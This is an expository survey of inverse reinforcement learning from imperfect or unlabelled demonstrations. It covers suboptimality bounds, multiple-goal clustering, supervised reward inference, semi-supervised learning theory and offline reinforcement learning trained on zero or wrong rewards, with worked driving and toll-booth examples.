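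A second environment can also determine V, up to a constant. If the same expert drives on dry roads and on ice, the formula holds in both environments, with the same r but different dynamics and a different V. Subtracting one version from the other removes r. With 100 states and 5 actions, this leaves 500 equations for 200 unknown values of V. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which such equations identify the reward up to a constant, and proposes that one expert in a changing environment might be as useful as several experts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. These results assume that the expert chooses actions with the probabilities given by the maximum-entropy model.

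Trajectories of unknown quality don't constrain V or the penalties. Whatever the expert's reward is, the strangers may be pursuing it badly or pursuing something else. If their behaviour doesn't depend on the expert's reward, their drives are equally likely under every candidate reward, so the drives provide no evidence for one over another. The drives could still help the learner estimate the dynamics, but here it already knows them.

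The difficulty applies to the expert as well as to strangers. As Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supervised Reward Inference*, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour doesn't determine a reward unless the learner also assumes how the reward leads to behaviour. For the expert, the learner assumes that they act optimally or nearly so. To learn anything about the reward from an unlabelled drive, the learner needs a separate assumption for that drive.

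### Demonstrators with a known suboptimality bound

One such assumption is that a driver is only slightly imperfect. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Poiani, Curti and colleagues add other demonstrators to an optimal expert and assume a suboptimality bound ξ for each, meaning that from any starting state, the demonstrator's expected total reward is at most ξ below the expert's. Their example is a racing team that has recordings of professionals, test drivers and promising beginners.

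In their smallest case, the drivers differ in only one decision. Imagine two toll booths that lead to the same road. The expert takes the left booth and the other driver takes the right one. The rewards of the two booths, r₁ and r₂, lie between 0 and 1, so each candidate reward is a point in a square with an area of 1. The expert's choice implies r₁ ≥ r₂, which leaves half of the square. The other driver loses r₁ − r₂, so the bound adds r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. The feasible area is then

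1/2 − (1 − ξ)²/2

for ξ up to 1. With ξ = 0.2, it is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, and with ξ = 0.5 it is 0.375. Once ξ reaches 1, the area is 0.5 again and the bound has no effect, because two rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

A smaller bound pushes the feasible rewards towards the line r₁ = r₂, where the booths are equally good. The demonstrator's mistake is informative because someone has told us that it lost little reward. Without the bound, we would know only that a car went through the right-hand booth.

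For longer drives, Poiani and colleagues prove that the bound limits the total of the penalties that the demonstrator incurs along the way. For a single action a in state s, this means

ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ / (n · π(a|s))

where n is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes a there. Suppose a driver is always in the same state, with γ = 0.9, and always makes the same mistake. Then n is 10, and each mistake can cost at most ξ/10. If a driver passes through the state only once and makes the mistake 10% of the time, the limit is 10ξ, which may be too high to exclude anything. Frequent mistakes by good drivers are the most informative.

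The limit applies only to actions that the demonstrator takes and the expert doesn't, so a second driver who behaves exactly like the expert adds nothing. The bound also doesn't address shaping, since V doesn't appear in it. Even with a thousand good drivers with known bounds, only the fixed range of rewards could limit V.

A known upper bound also never excludes a constant reward, under which every driver does equally well, but a lower bound would. If we know that the right-hand booth is at least 0.2 worse, then r₁ − r₂ ≥ 0.2, which leaves an area of 0.32. Poiani and colleagues show that their theory also covers lower bounds, although they require the shortfall in every state.

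### Where a bound could come from

Poiani and colleagues allow ξ to be a crude overestimate, and give formulas for cases where the designer knows why the demonstrator differs from the expert. One formula applies to a driver with the same reward but a different discount factor γ′:

ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, totals can never differ by more than 10. The formula gives about 1.8 when γ′ is 0.89, but when γ′ is 0.8 it gives 10, which is no improvement on that limit.

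Suppose a driver has the same reward but a different car, and the absolute differences between the two cars' transition probabilities are summed for each state and action. At γ = 0.9, the formula gives 180 times the largest sum, and it is useful only if that sum is below about 0.056. A designer who knows the other car that well could instead use the driver's behaviour directly, as with the dry and icy roads.

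### A smaller set that is harder to estimate

Bounds shrink the feasible set, but they don't make it easier to estimate. Poiani and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action, and gets back a sample of the next state and of each demonstrator's action. They prove that, in the worst case, locating the set to within a distance ε takes at least as many queries as with the expert alone. A further lower limit applies when ξ is smaller than p, the lowest probability with which a demonstrator takes any of the actions it uses. This limit grows with

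ξ² / (p³ε²)

so halving p multiplies it by eight.

This is because p is in the denominator of the limit on the penalty. If ξ = 0.005 and a driver makes a certain mistake 1% of the time, the penalty for that mistake is at most 0.5, assuming one visit. A learner that sees the mistake twice in 100 samples would estimate its probability at 2% and put the limit at 0.25. A learner that never sees it would put no limit on the penalty.

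When ξ is at most p, a learner can achieve the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, by sampling every state and action equally often. But a learner working from an archive can't choose what to observe, and Poiani and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Kim and colleagues: no optimal demonstrator

An optimal expert may not exist. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use only imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared bound ξₖ. They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure d, scaled to add up to 1, and each reward by non-negative numbers that also add up to 1. The average reward per step is then r·d, and the demonstrator's shortfall is

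gap(r, d) = (the highest r·d′ of any policy) − r·d

A demonstrator rules out every reward under which its shortfall exceeds its bound. The joint feasible set contains the rewards that survive all the demonstrators:

gap(r, dₖ) ≤ ξₖ for every k

These conditions are equivalent to linear inequalities, so a standard solver can search the set when there are few enough states and actions.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. It strictly shrinks exactly when some reward that has survived so far gives the new demonstrator a shortfall above its bound. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition:

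ξ′ < α / N

Here ξ′ is the new bound, N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside those pairs. If earlier drivers visited 400 pairs and 20% of the new driver's visits are to other pairs, ξ′ must be below 0.0005. This limit is so small because the rewards of all pairs add up to 1.

Two theorems concern how well the joint set identifies the optimal behaviour, whose occupancy measure is d*. Both assume that the declared bounds are true, and both use the worst gap, which is the largest value of gap(r, d*) over all rewards r in the set. If the worst gap is zero, the unobserved optimal policy is optimal under every reward in the set.

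The theorem based on closeness takes any weighted average of the demonstrators, with occupancy d and average bound ξ, and proves that

worst gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ξ

where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Under any remaining reward, the average demonstrator falls short by at most ξ. Replacing it with the optimal policy changes the average reward by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1. Several drivers with different faults can therefore do better together than any one of them, provided that their average is close to optimal and their bounds are small.

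The other theorem is based on coverage. Take any wrong reward r̃, meaning one with gap(r̃, d*) > δ. The theorem requires a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, and a demonstrator k, such that

(r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0 and ξₖ − δ ≤ gap(r′, dₖ) ≤ ξₖ

For the demonstrator to rule out r̃, its shortfall relative to the optimal policy must already be close to the demonstrator's bound under r′, and must grow past that bound when the reward changes from r′ to r̃. If every wrong reward can be ruled out this way, the worst gap is at most δ.

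### Why coverage is not enough

Kim and colleagues say the coverage theorem needs no near-optimal demonstrator. A small example shows how demanding its condition is. At each step, a car arrives at random at one of two junctions, each with a right and a wrong turning. The true reward is 1/2 for a right turning and 0 for a wrong one. One driver always turns correctly at the first junction and wrongly at the second, and another does the opposite. The optimal driver averages 1/2 and these two drivers each average 1/4, so their true bounds are 1/4.

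If we reverse the reward so that the wrong turnings earn 1/2, each specialist still averages 1/4 and the highest possible average is still 1/2. The reversed reward is therefore in the joint feasible set, even though the specialists have between them taken every turning and the optimal driver earns nothing under it.

This holds beyond the example. A constant reward always satisfies the declared bounds, because every demonstrator's shortfall under it is zero. Suppose we add a small reward for an action that the optimal driver never takes. The new reward also satisfies the bounds as long as no demonstrator's shortfall under it exceeds the smallest bound, and the optimal driver's shortfall can be as large as that bound. So the worst gap is at least as large as the smallest bound, unless no policy can take the action often enough to gain that much. A true bound can't be smaller than the demonstrator's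 actual shortfall, so precise recovery requires a demonstrator who is close to optimal.

The coverage condition fails for a related reason. If the only reward is for an action that the optimal driver never takes, the optimal driver can't earn more reward than anyone else, so no demonstrator satisfies the first inequality. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a worst gap smaller than the one such a reward produces.

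### Choosing one reward from the set

In practice, Kim and colleagues choose the reward from the set that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average reward and that of a baseline policy they know or assume to be much worse. This rule excludes constant rewards whenever a better choice exists, and it uses information that the bounds don't contain.

The grid experiment had 20 × 20 squares, a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. In the coverage case, each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. Each supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The score was the shortfall of the true optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better:

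| Demonstrators | Feasible set: 1 | Feasible set: 20 | Maximum entropy: 1 | Maximum entropy: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy hardly benefited from more specialists because it fits the typical behaviour, and nearly all of them ignored any given portal. Kim and colleagues prove that it can fail badly in an even simpler case. One demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and has a small bound. Others always take the worse action and have a bound of 1, so they don't narrow the feasible set, but a maximum-entropy learner still counts them as evidence. If it assumes a standard amount of randomness for everyone, two bad demonstrators are enough to make it rate the worse action higher by at least half the largest possible margin.

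Kim and colleagues tested a language model on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Five artificial demonstrators each used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B with an extra output for scoring, and measured how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. This rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

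These results are for the whole procedure, including the baseline. In the arithmetic test, the baseline wrote a placeholder for every tool, so the demonstrators differed from it only in their correct calls. Rewarding that difference would favour correct calls even without the bounds. Kim and colleagues did not test the selection rule without the bounds, or give the maximum-entropy learner the same baseline, so it isn't clear how much the bounds contributed.

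### When a declared bound is wrong

A bound that is too high keeps the true reward but excludes fewer others, while one that is too low can exclude the true reward. At the toll booths, suppose the true rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, so the other driver loses 0.5, but the declared bound is ξ = 0.2. The feasible region still has area 0.18, but it doesn't contain the true reward, so the learner greatly underestimates how much the choice of booth matters.

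An error in the bounds may not show up in the data. A constant reward satisfies every upper bound, so even very low bounds never leave the set of allowed rewards empty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest starting with high values and lowering them gradually, while checking performance on validation data and how far the learned reward violates the constraints. These checks may reveal a conflict between the bounds and the selection rule, but a reward under which all the demonstrators score well would still pass the constraint check.

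Both experiments also used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator. In the second row of the table, the demonstrators ranged from knowing one portal to knowing all 20, so the common bound didn't reflect how good each one was. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when someone estimates a separate bound for each demonstrator and gets some wrong.

Even a bound calculated from a formula can be false. Poiani and colleagues say that ξ = ε/(1 − γ) is valid if the absolute differences between a demonstrator's action probabilities and the expert's add up to at most ε in every state. Suppose a driver earns 1 for every step on the road and nothing in the ditch, with γ = 0.9. An expert who never leaves the road earns a discounted total of 10. A driver who has a 10% chance of going into the ditch at each step, and then stays there, earns about 5.3. Their action probabilities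 differ by a total of 0.2, so the formula gives ξ = 2, but the true difference in earnings is about 4.7. The formula ignores that one mistake can affect all later rewards. A correct bound of this kind would hold for every reward, so it would exclude none.

A wrong assumption about the expert can also exclude the true reward from the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that this can happen when the learner assumes the wrong discount factors for a group of experts.

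Comparisons between demonstrators are additional labels, but they are less prone to one of these problems. If somebody knows that Ann outperforms Ben by at least 0.1 and Ben outperforms Carl by at least 0.2, the values of the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3 under any reward that remains. This excludes constant rewards, so contradictory comparisons can leave the set of rewards empty and reveal that something is wrong.

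### A shared population of goals

Bounds require somebody to assess each demonstrator. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, instead make an assumption about the archive as a whole. They assume that every trajectory comes from someone who pursues one of at most K goals reasonably well, and that the new driver, whose goal the learner wants to know, belongs to the same population. The learner first finds the goals by expectation-maximization:

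1. Start with K random sets of reward weights, θ₁ to θ_K, and a share ρⱼ of the population for each.
2. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it came from each goal. This is proportional to ρⱼ times the probability of the trajectory's actions under θⱼ.
3. Set each ρⱼ to the average of these probabilities. Refit each θⱼ to all the trajectories, weighted by the same probabilities, and return to step 2.

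Each trajectory is judged by how probable it is under each goal relative to the others, so a trajectory that is improbable under every goal can still clearly belong to one of them. The baseline of Audiffren and colleagues has only one reward, so it doesn't make this comparison.

The learner then uses the new driver's recording to estimate how likely each goal is. Suppose 60% of the archive is careful driving and 40% is aggressive, and the new drive is three times as probable under the aggressive reward as under the careful one. The odds that the driver is aggressive are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of two thirds. To act under this uncertainty, the learner averages the two rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and finds the best policy for that average. This policy maximises the expected reward.

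In a test on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, five of the 12 trajectories came from someone who avoided puddles and seven from someone who ignored them. The learner was set to look for five goals, but it found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies of these. One trajectory missed the puddles even though it came from the person who ignored them. After one round, the learner gave it a 30% chance of coming from the person who avoided puddles, which is reasonable because either person might have taken that route.

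In a highway experiment, one person drove in four styles. The new driver avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. Using the archive to find the goals worked much better than learning from the new drive alone, and better than treating all the drives as the work of a single expert.

The archive narrows the choice here by reducing the possible goals to a short list. If the new driver wants something that nobody in the archive wants, the true reward isn't on the list, but Bayes' rule may still assign a high probability to a reward that is on it. The method can also infer the wrong reward for an incompetent driver, because it attributes differences in behaviour to differences in goals. A driver who tries to avoid other cars but keeps hitting them may look like one who enjoys collisions.

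The method also doesn't resolve the original ambiguity within each group. Its assumption about random actions helps it pick one reward, but can't rule out shaped rewards that predict the same actions.

Later methods relax parts of the population assumption. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes Bayesian versions from 2012 and 2021 that use a Dirichlet process, a model that lets the number of groups grow with the data. It also notes that most methods of this kind handle only discrete states. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the goal change from one step to the next, so it can model a driver who hurries to work and then looks for a parking space. It still assumes a finite list of rewards and a particular kind of randomness at every step.

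### Learning the link from tasks with known rewards

All the methods so far assume how a reward leads to behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues learn this link from examples, in a method they call SRI:

1. Collect many tasks with known rewards. For each, record some behaviour and score a sample of states, which need not appear in the recordings.
2. Train a network to predict the score of a state from the task's recordings and the state itself.
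3. For a new task, give the network only the recordings, and train a policy on the rewards it predicts.

The new recordings can be unlabelled and of any quality, and they don't have to be attempts at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in a given place, but the recordings only showed the arm reaching towards that place. Policies trained on SRI's rewards scored 0.822, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.903, and none of the three imitation methods scored above zero.

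Even consistently wrong behaviour can identify the goal. If every demonstrator reaches for the mirror image of the target, the network can learn to reverse the error. Random errors are harder to correct because they destroy information. SRI did substantially better with reversible errors than with very noisy behaviour.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions and with unlimited training data, SRI predicts the average reward given the behaviour:

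r̂(s) = E[r(s) | recordings]

They also prove that the best policy for this average earns the highest expected reward achievable given the recordings. Because the average is over the training tasks, the prediction depends on the mix of those tasks when the recordings fit more than one reward. Suppose half of the training drivers who brake at bends are afraid of the ditch, and the other half like driving slowly. If both groups drive identically, SRI predicts a reward halfway between the two groups' rewards, whichever kind of driver is in the new recording.

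The method therefore depends on new drivers resembling those in the training tasks, both in their goals and in how they pursue them. A designer could ask volunteers to drive with specified goals on a test track and score the results. But people following instructions while being watched may drive differently from commuters, and SRI would then infer the wrong rewards for the commuters.

SRI also needs considerable supervision. The gesture test used 1,280 tasks, with 100 recordings and 10,000 scored states for each. In another pick-and-place test, the arm in the recordings circled the wrong position. SRI scored 0.78 with the same amount of data, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 scored states for each. New recordings are easy to collect, but learning the link that makes them informative takes many tasks and scored states.

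### One archive, several conclusions

Suppose the expert always brakes before a certain bend, and most of the strangers in the archive never do. The learner knows the dynamics and has no scores for the strangers' drives. What it can conclude from them depends on the assumption it adds:

| Assumption about the strangers | What it implies about not braking |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond what the expert's drives show |
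| Each is at most ξ worse than the expert (Poiani and colleagues) | It costs little, if ξ is small |
| Everyone, including the best driver, has a bound (Kim and colleagues) | Neither choice costs much, but either may be the better one |
| Everyone has one of K goals, and the expert has one of them too (Babeş-Vroman and colleagues) | The strangers probably want something else, and the expert's reward is the one for the group that brakes |
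| Behaviour reflects rewards as it did in the training tasks (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Whatever not braking earned, on average, in training tasks with similar recordings |

The earlier methods fit the same pattern. MESSI's penalty would make the reward for not braking nearly as high as the reward for braking if the drives were otherwise alike. A class prior would require some share of the strangers' states to count as successes.

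Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. A designer can test SRI by hiding the rewards of some training tasks and predicting them. Estimating a suboptimality bound requires scores for some of the demonstrator's drives, and the bound must also hold for the unscored drives. For a population of goals, the designer can check how well the groups predict new trajectories, but good predictions don't show that the groups' rewards are right, because a shaped reward can predict the same behaviour. In each case, the most direct check on the reward requires more labels.

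## When does unlabelled data make the learned reward more accurate?

Labels are expensive, so it is useful to know how many of them an unlabelled archive can replace. Learning theorists have studied this mostly for classification and regression. Their results apply most directly to labels that are close to the reward, such as "successful" or a score on a state, and don't cover inferring the reward from an expert's behaviour.

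### What a label is worth

Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, consider a mixture of two classes. In the easier of their two cases, the learner knows the distribution of observations in each class but not the class prior η. The relative value of labelled and unlabelled samples is then the ratio of their Fisher information about η. Fisher information measures how precisely a sample determines η.

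Suppose again that a gripper is holding the block in 80% of success images and 32% of failure images, and that η is 0.5. A labelled image carries 1/(η(1 − η)) = 4 units of information. An unlabelled image shows only whether the gripper is holding the block, which it is in 56% of all images. It carries (0.80 − 0.32)²/(0.56 × 0.44), or about 0.94 units, so one labelled image is worth about 4.3 unlabelled ones. If the gripper held the block in every success image and no failure image, the two kinds of image would be worth the same, because the label could be read from whether the gripper was holding the block.

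In the harder case, the learner knows the two distributions but not which one belongs to the successes. The unlabelled data fit equally well either way, so the learner needs some labels. Castelli and Cover show that labelled samples are exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones. Each label reduces the chance of mistaking which distribution is which by a roughly constant factor, so a handful may be enough, as it was for Pan and colleagues.

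This is close to the best case for an archive of unlabelled data, because labels are needed only to show which groups are good and which are bad. But it assumes that the groups are already known exactly and that each is wholly good or wholly bad.

### At most a factor of two

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) drop these assumptions. Their learner is given the exact distribution of the unlabelled observations, as if it had infinitely many of them, but no information about how the labels relate to that distribution.

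Suppose a drive is acceptable if its top speed is no higher than some unknown limit. A learner with only labelled drives can set the limit at the top speed of the fastest drive labelled acceptable. A learner that also has the archive of unlabelled drives can find the archived drives whose top speeds lie between those of the fastest drive labelled acceptable and the slowest labelled unacceptable, and set the limit at their median. To be 95% sure of misjudging no more than 0.05% of drives, the first learner needs at most about 6,000 labels and the second at most about 3,700. No method can guarantee this with fewer than about 2,300. As the required confidence increases, the archive reduces the number of labels needed by at most about half.

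In the worst case, two clear clusters of speeds in the archive are no more informative than evenly spread speeds, because the speed limit may fall in the middle of a cluster. Ben-David and colleagues compare the speed axis to a strip of rubber. Stretching the crowded parts and squeezing the empty ones turns any smooth distribution of speeds into an even one, and the speed limit is still a single cutoff on the stretched axis.

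They prove similar limits, up to a constant factor, for noisy labels and for rules made of several intervals, and conjecture that such limits hold generally. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, give a result in the opposite direction, so the factor of two for a speed limit may not hold for every kind of classifier.

Assuming that the classes form groups helps only if the learner uses the assumption in the right way. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the bad drives follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the good ones an equally wide curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 1, which is also where the mixture is densest. SSIRL's hat loss would push the boundary away from there. In another example, the good drives are centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The mixture now has a sparse region, but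 a boundary at its sparsest point misclassifies about 10.8% of drives, compared with 8.5% for the best boundary. (The paper gives 0.21 and 0.17, which seem to be the sums of the two classes' error rates instead of their averages.)

### Gaps that only the archive can show

*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) makes a stronger assumption and gets a more encouraging result. It assumes that observations come from a few groups with sharp edges, and that the quantity to predict, such as the reward of a drive, varies smoothly within a group but can jump between groups. Let γ be the width of the gap between groups, n the number of labelled observations, m the number of unlabelled ones and d the number of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Neighbouring labelled observations are roughly n^(−1/d) apart, and neighbouring unlabelled ones roughly m^(−1/d).

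Unlabelled data improve the prediction when the gap is too narrow for the labelled data to show but wide enough for the unlabelled data:

m^(−1/d) < γ < n^(−1/d)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With two features, 100 labelled drives are about 0.1 apart and a million unlabelled ones about 0.001 apart. If the gap is 0.3, the labelled drives show it by themselves. If it is 0.03, a learner without the archive blurs the rewards on the two sides together, and the archive prevents this. If it is 0.0005, even the archive doesn't show it. Overlapping groups can also benefit, since drives are denser where two groups overlap, and enough unlabelled drives reveal the edge of that region.

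This helps explain why earlier theorists disagreed. A learner with enough labels will find any fixed gap without the archive, so the archive has no long-run advantage. But for any limited number of labels, some gaps are narrow enough that the archive helps.

The guarantee requires m to be much larger than n^(2d). For 100 labelled drives and two features, that means far more than 100 million unlabelled drives. For the fifteen features of Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, it means far more than 10⁶⁰. Drives also stay far apart when there are many features. With fifteen, the spacing is about 0.74 for 100 labelled drives and still about 0.4 for a million unlabelled ones. Real drives don't fill all fifteen dimensions evenly, so these figures probably overstate the problem, but it still seems better to choose a short list of features before relying on groups.

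### Which way the causes run

All three results depend on a link between the unlabelled observations and the labels. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a general reason to expect this link in some problems and not in others. It assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If the input causes the label, more unlabelled inputs therefore contain no information about the mechanism, which is what the learner has to learn. If the label causes the input, the mechanism affects which inputs occur, so unlabelled inputs may help. In the paper's example of handwritten digits, the intention to write a 7 causes the image, so images of 7s resemble each other and can form a group before anyone labels them.

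Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea by sorting datasets from other people's experiments by the direction of cause and effect. In seven regression datasets, the quantity to predict seemed to cause some of the inputs, and unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven (p = 0.016). In nine others, the inputs seemed to be the causes, and unlabelled data usually helped little (p = 0.65). The classification results were similar, but the inputs were clearly the causes in only one of eight datasets in one collection and three of 26 in another. The sorting was also subjective, although they sorted the regression datasets before analysing the results. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) later reported the same pattern in language tasks.

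Unlabelled inputs can help even when the input is the cause, so Schölkopf and colleagues go slightly too far in calling them "pointless" in that case. In the speed limit example, a drive's speed determines its label, yet knowing the distribution of speeds can reduce the number of labels needed by up to half. The distribution shows where a mistake would affect the most drives, although it contains no information about where the limit is.

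They don't discuss rewards, so applying their argument to rewards is an extrapolation. A state's reward depends on the state. On a test track, the distance to an obstacle determines the score, and recordings from public roads show which distances are common but not how the scoring formula treats them. Unscored states should therefore add little, except by showing where accuracy matters most. But a trajectory depends on the reward of whoever produced it. A driver who fears the ditch slows down at the bend, so inferring the fear from the slowing means inferring a cause from its effect. A large collection of unlabelled trajectories could therefore contain information about rewards. The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues uses this information by looking for a short list of goals that explains the whole collection.

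The contrast is less sharp in practice because people choose which states to visit. In an archive of skilled driving, high-reward states are common because the drivers sought them out, so the reward influenced which unscored states the archive contains. Something similar may explain why pseudo-labels made He and colleagues' preference model more accurate, even though the answers cause the judgements and not the reverse. The answers, written by people and language models, were mostly meant to be good. Another possible explanation is that self-training brought out knowledge from the model's earlier training.

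Even when the reward is the cause of the trajectories, *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes only that learning from unlabelled data is possible in principle. Unlabelled trajectories contain information about the rewards of the agents that produced them, which may differ from the expert's reward. MESSI did worse with unlabelled drives than without them when none of those drives resembled the expert's.

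### Zero rewards for everything unlabelled

Most experiments with unlabelled data judge the learned reward by how well a policy trained on it performs, rather than measuring the reward's accuracy directly. But unlabelled data can improve the policy while making the reward less accurate.

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, or the lowest possible reward if that isn't zero. They then run ordinary offline reinforcement learning on the labelled and unlabelled transitions together, without training a reward model. Konyushkova and colleagues also found that giving unlabelled frames a reward of zero helped in their robot-arm experiments, but they used those zeros to train a reward model, which could then correct some of them.

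One set of tests used a simulated hopping robot, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The scores are averages over ten runs, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Unlabelled data given zero reward | Unlabelled data given true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
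| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding the unlabelled data with zero rewards helped in five of the seven settings. In the last row, the policy scored 95.9 even though random behaviour kept its true reward and expert hopping received zero. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and 99% of that behaviour came from an expert, so the policy probably succeeded by imitating it. Yu and colleagues also attribute these gains to the quality of the pooled behaviour.

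The row in which both the labelled and unlabelled data are expert data has a different explanation. Only 1% of the transitions had labels, and the rest were given a reward of zero. The labelled transitions were distributed like the rest, so each state and action received on average 1% of its true reward. Dividing every reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, so the incorrect zeros did no harm.

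Yu and colleagues prove a general bound in which the zero rewards add bias, while the extra data reduce sampling error. The bias grows linearly with the planning horizon, but the sampling error grows with its square. A large unlabelled archive is therefore most likely to help, despite the wrong rewards, in long tasks with few labels.

The column with true rewards helps explain the two failures. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, true rewards did no better than zero rewards, so more accurate rewards wouldn't have prevented the loss. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, true rewards raised the score to 38.9 while zero rewards lowered it to 9.9, so the wrong rewards caused the loss. Yu and colleagues avoided both losses by keeping only the unlabelled transitions that the learner predicted would lead to high reward. This method scored 78.1 and 33.2 in the two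 settings, slightly better than using the labelled data alone.

Learning a reward model often worked less well than giving all the unlabelled data a reward of zero. In a medium-sized maze, where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal, zero rewards gave a score of 82.7, and a reward model trained on the labelled transitions gave 0. Across four tasks with doors and drawers, the average success rate was 56% with zero rewards and 41% with a reward model. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward models had too few labels to generalise well. They also point out that a reward model can overestimate rewards as well as underestimate them, and that training steers the policy towards states with overestimated rewards. A reward of zero is never an overestimate in these tasks. In a diagnostic check, around 60% of the unlabelled data came from successful attempts at the task, so most of the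 zeros were wrong.

A later theoretical paper, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), returns to labelling the archive with an estimated reward. The results of Yu et al. show that this approach needs to be compared with labelling the archive with zeros, though they don't show that estimating rewards is useless. If a learned reward produces a better policy than training without the archive, the improvement may come from the archive's behaviour rather than from the learned reward.

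### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced all the rewards in a dataset with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1 for each transition, or with the negatives of the true rewards. They trained around 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, mainly on 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots and 15 tasks with a robot arm.

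On several datasets from the hopping robot, the policies trained on wrong rewards often beat both the recorded behaviour and a policy that copied it. In a few cases they beat the policy trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of two things. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, so they assign low values to anything the data don't cover. The recordings also often stop when something goes wrong, so the data contain little about what happens afterwards.

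Suppose an archive of drives stops recording whenever a car leaves the road, and a pessimistic learner assumes a reward of −1 for each unrecorded step. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the reward be zero everywhere. Staying on the road earns a discounted total of 0. Leaving it earns 0 for that step and −1 for every later one, a discounted total of −9. The learner therefore stays on the road, even though it has no information about ditches. Suppose instead that the true reward is 0.5 for each step on the road, but the learner is given this reward with its sign reversed. Staying then earns −5 and leaving earns −0.5 − 9 = −9.5, so the learner still stays.

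More generally, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to maximising the given reward under the constraint of staying within the recorded states and actions. If every policy that stays within the data is good, even a completely wrong reward gives good results. But the right reward won't produce the right behaviour if the only way to stay within the data is to behave badly.

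The effect disappeared when the data included many ways to survive. On datasets collected by varied policies, agents trained with the wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. The Half-Cheetah recordings all last exactly 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality, and agents trained with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. But when the recordings came from an expert, all five algorithms reached expert level on Half-Cheetah even with wrong rewards, because staying within the data meant acting like the expert.

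To measure how much a dataset helps in this way, Li and colleagues propose the ratio

J* / (J* − J_wrong)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_wrong is the lowest return among the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the ratio is 5. If even that policy earns 100 or more, the ratio is infinite, as it was for the expert data from the hopping and walking robots.

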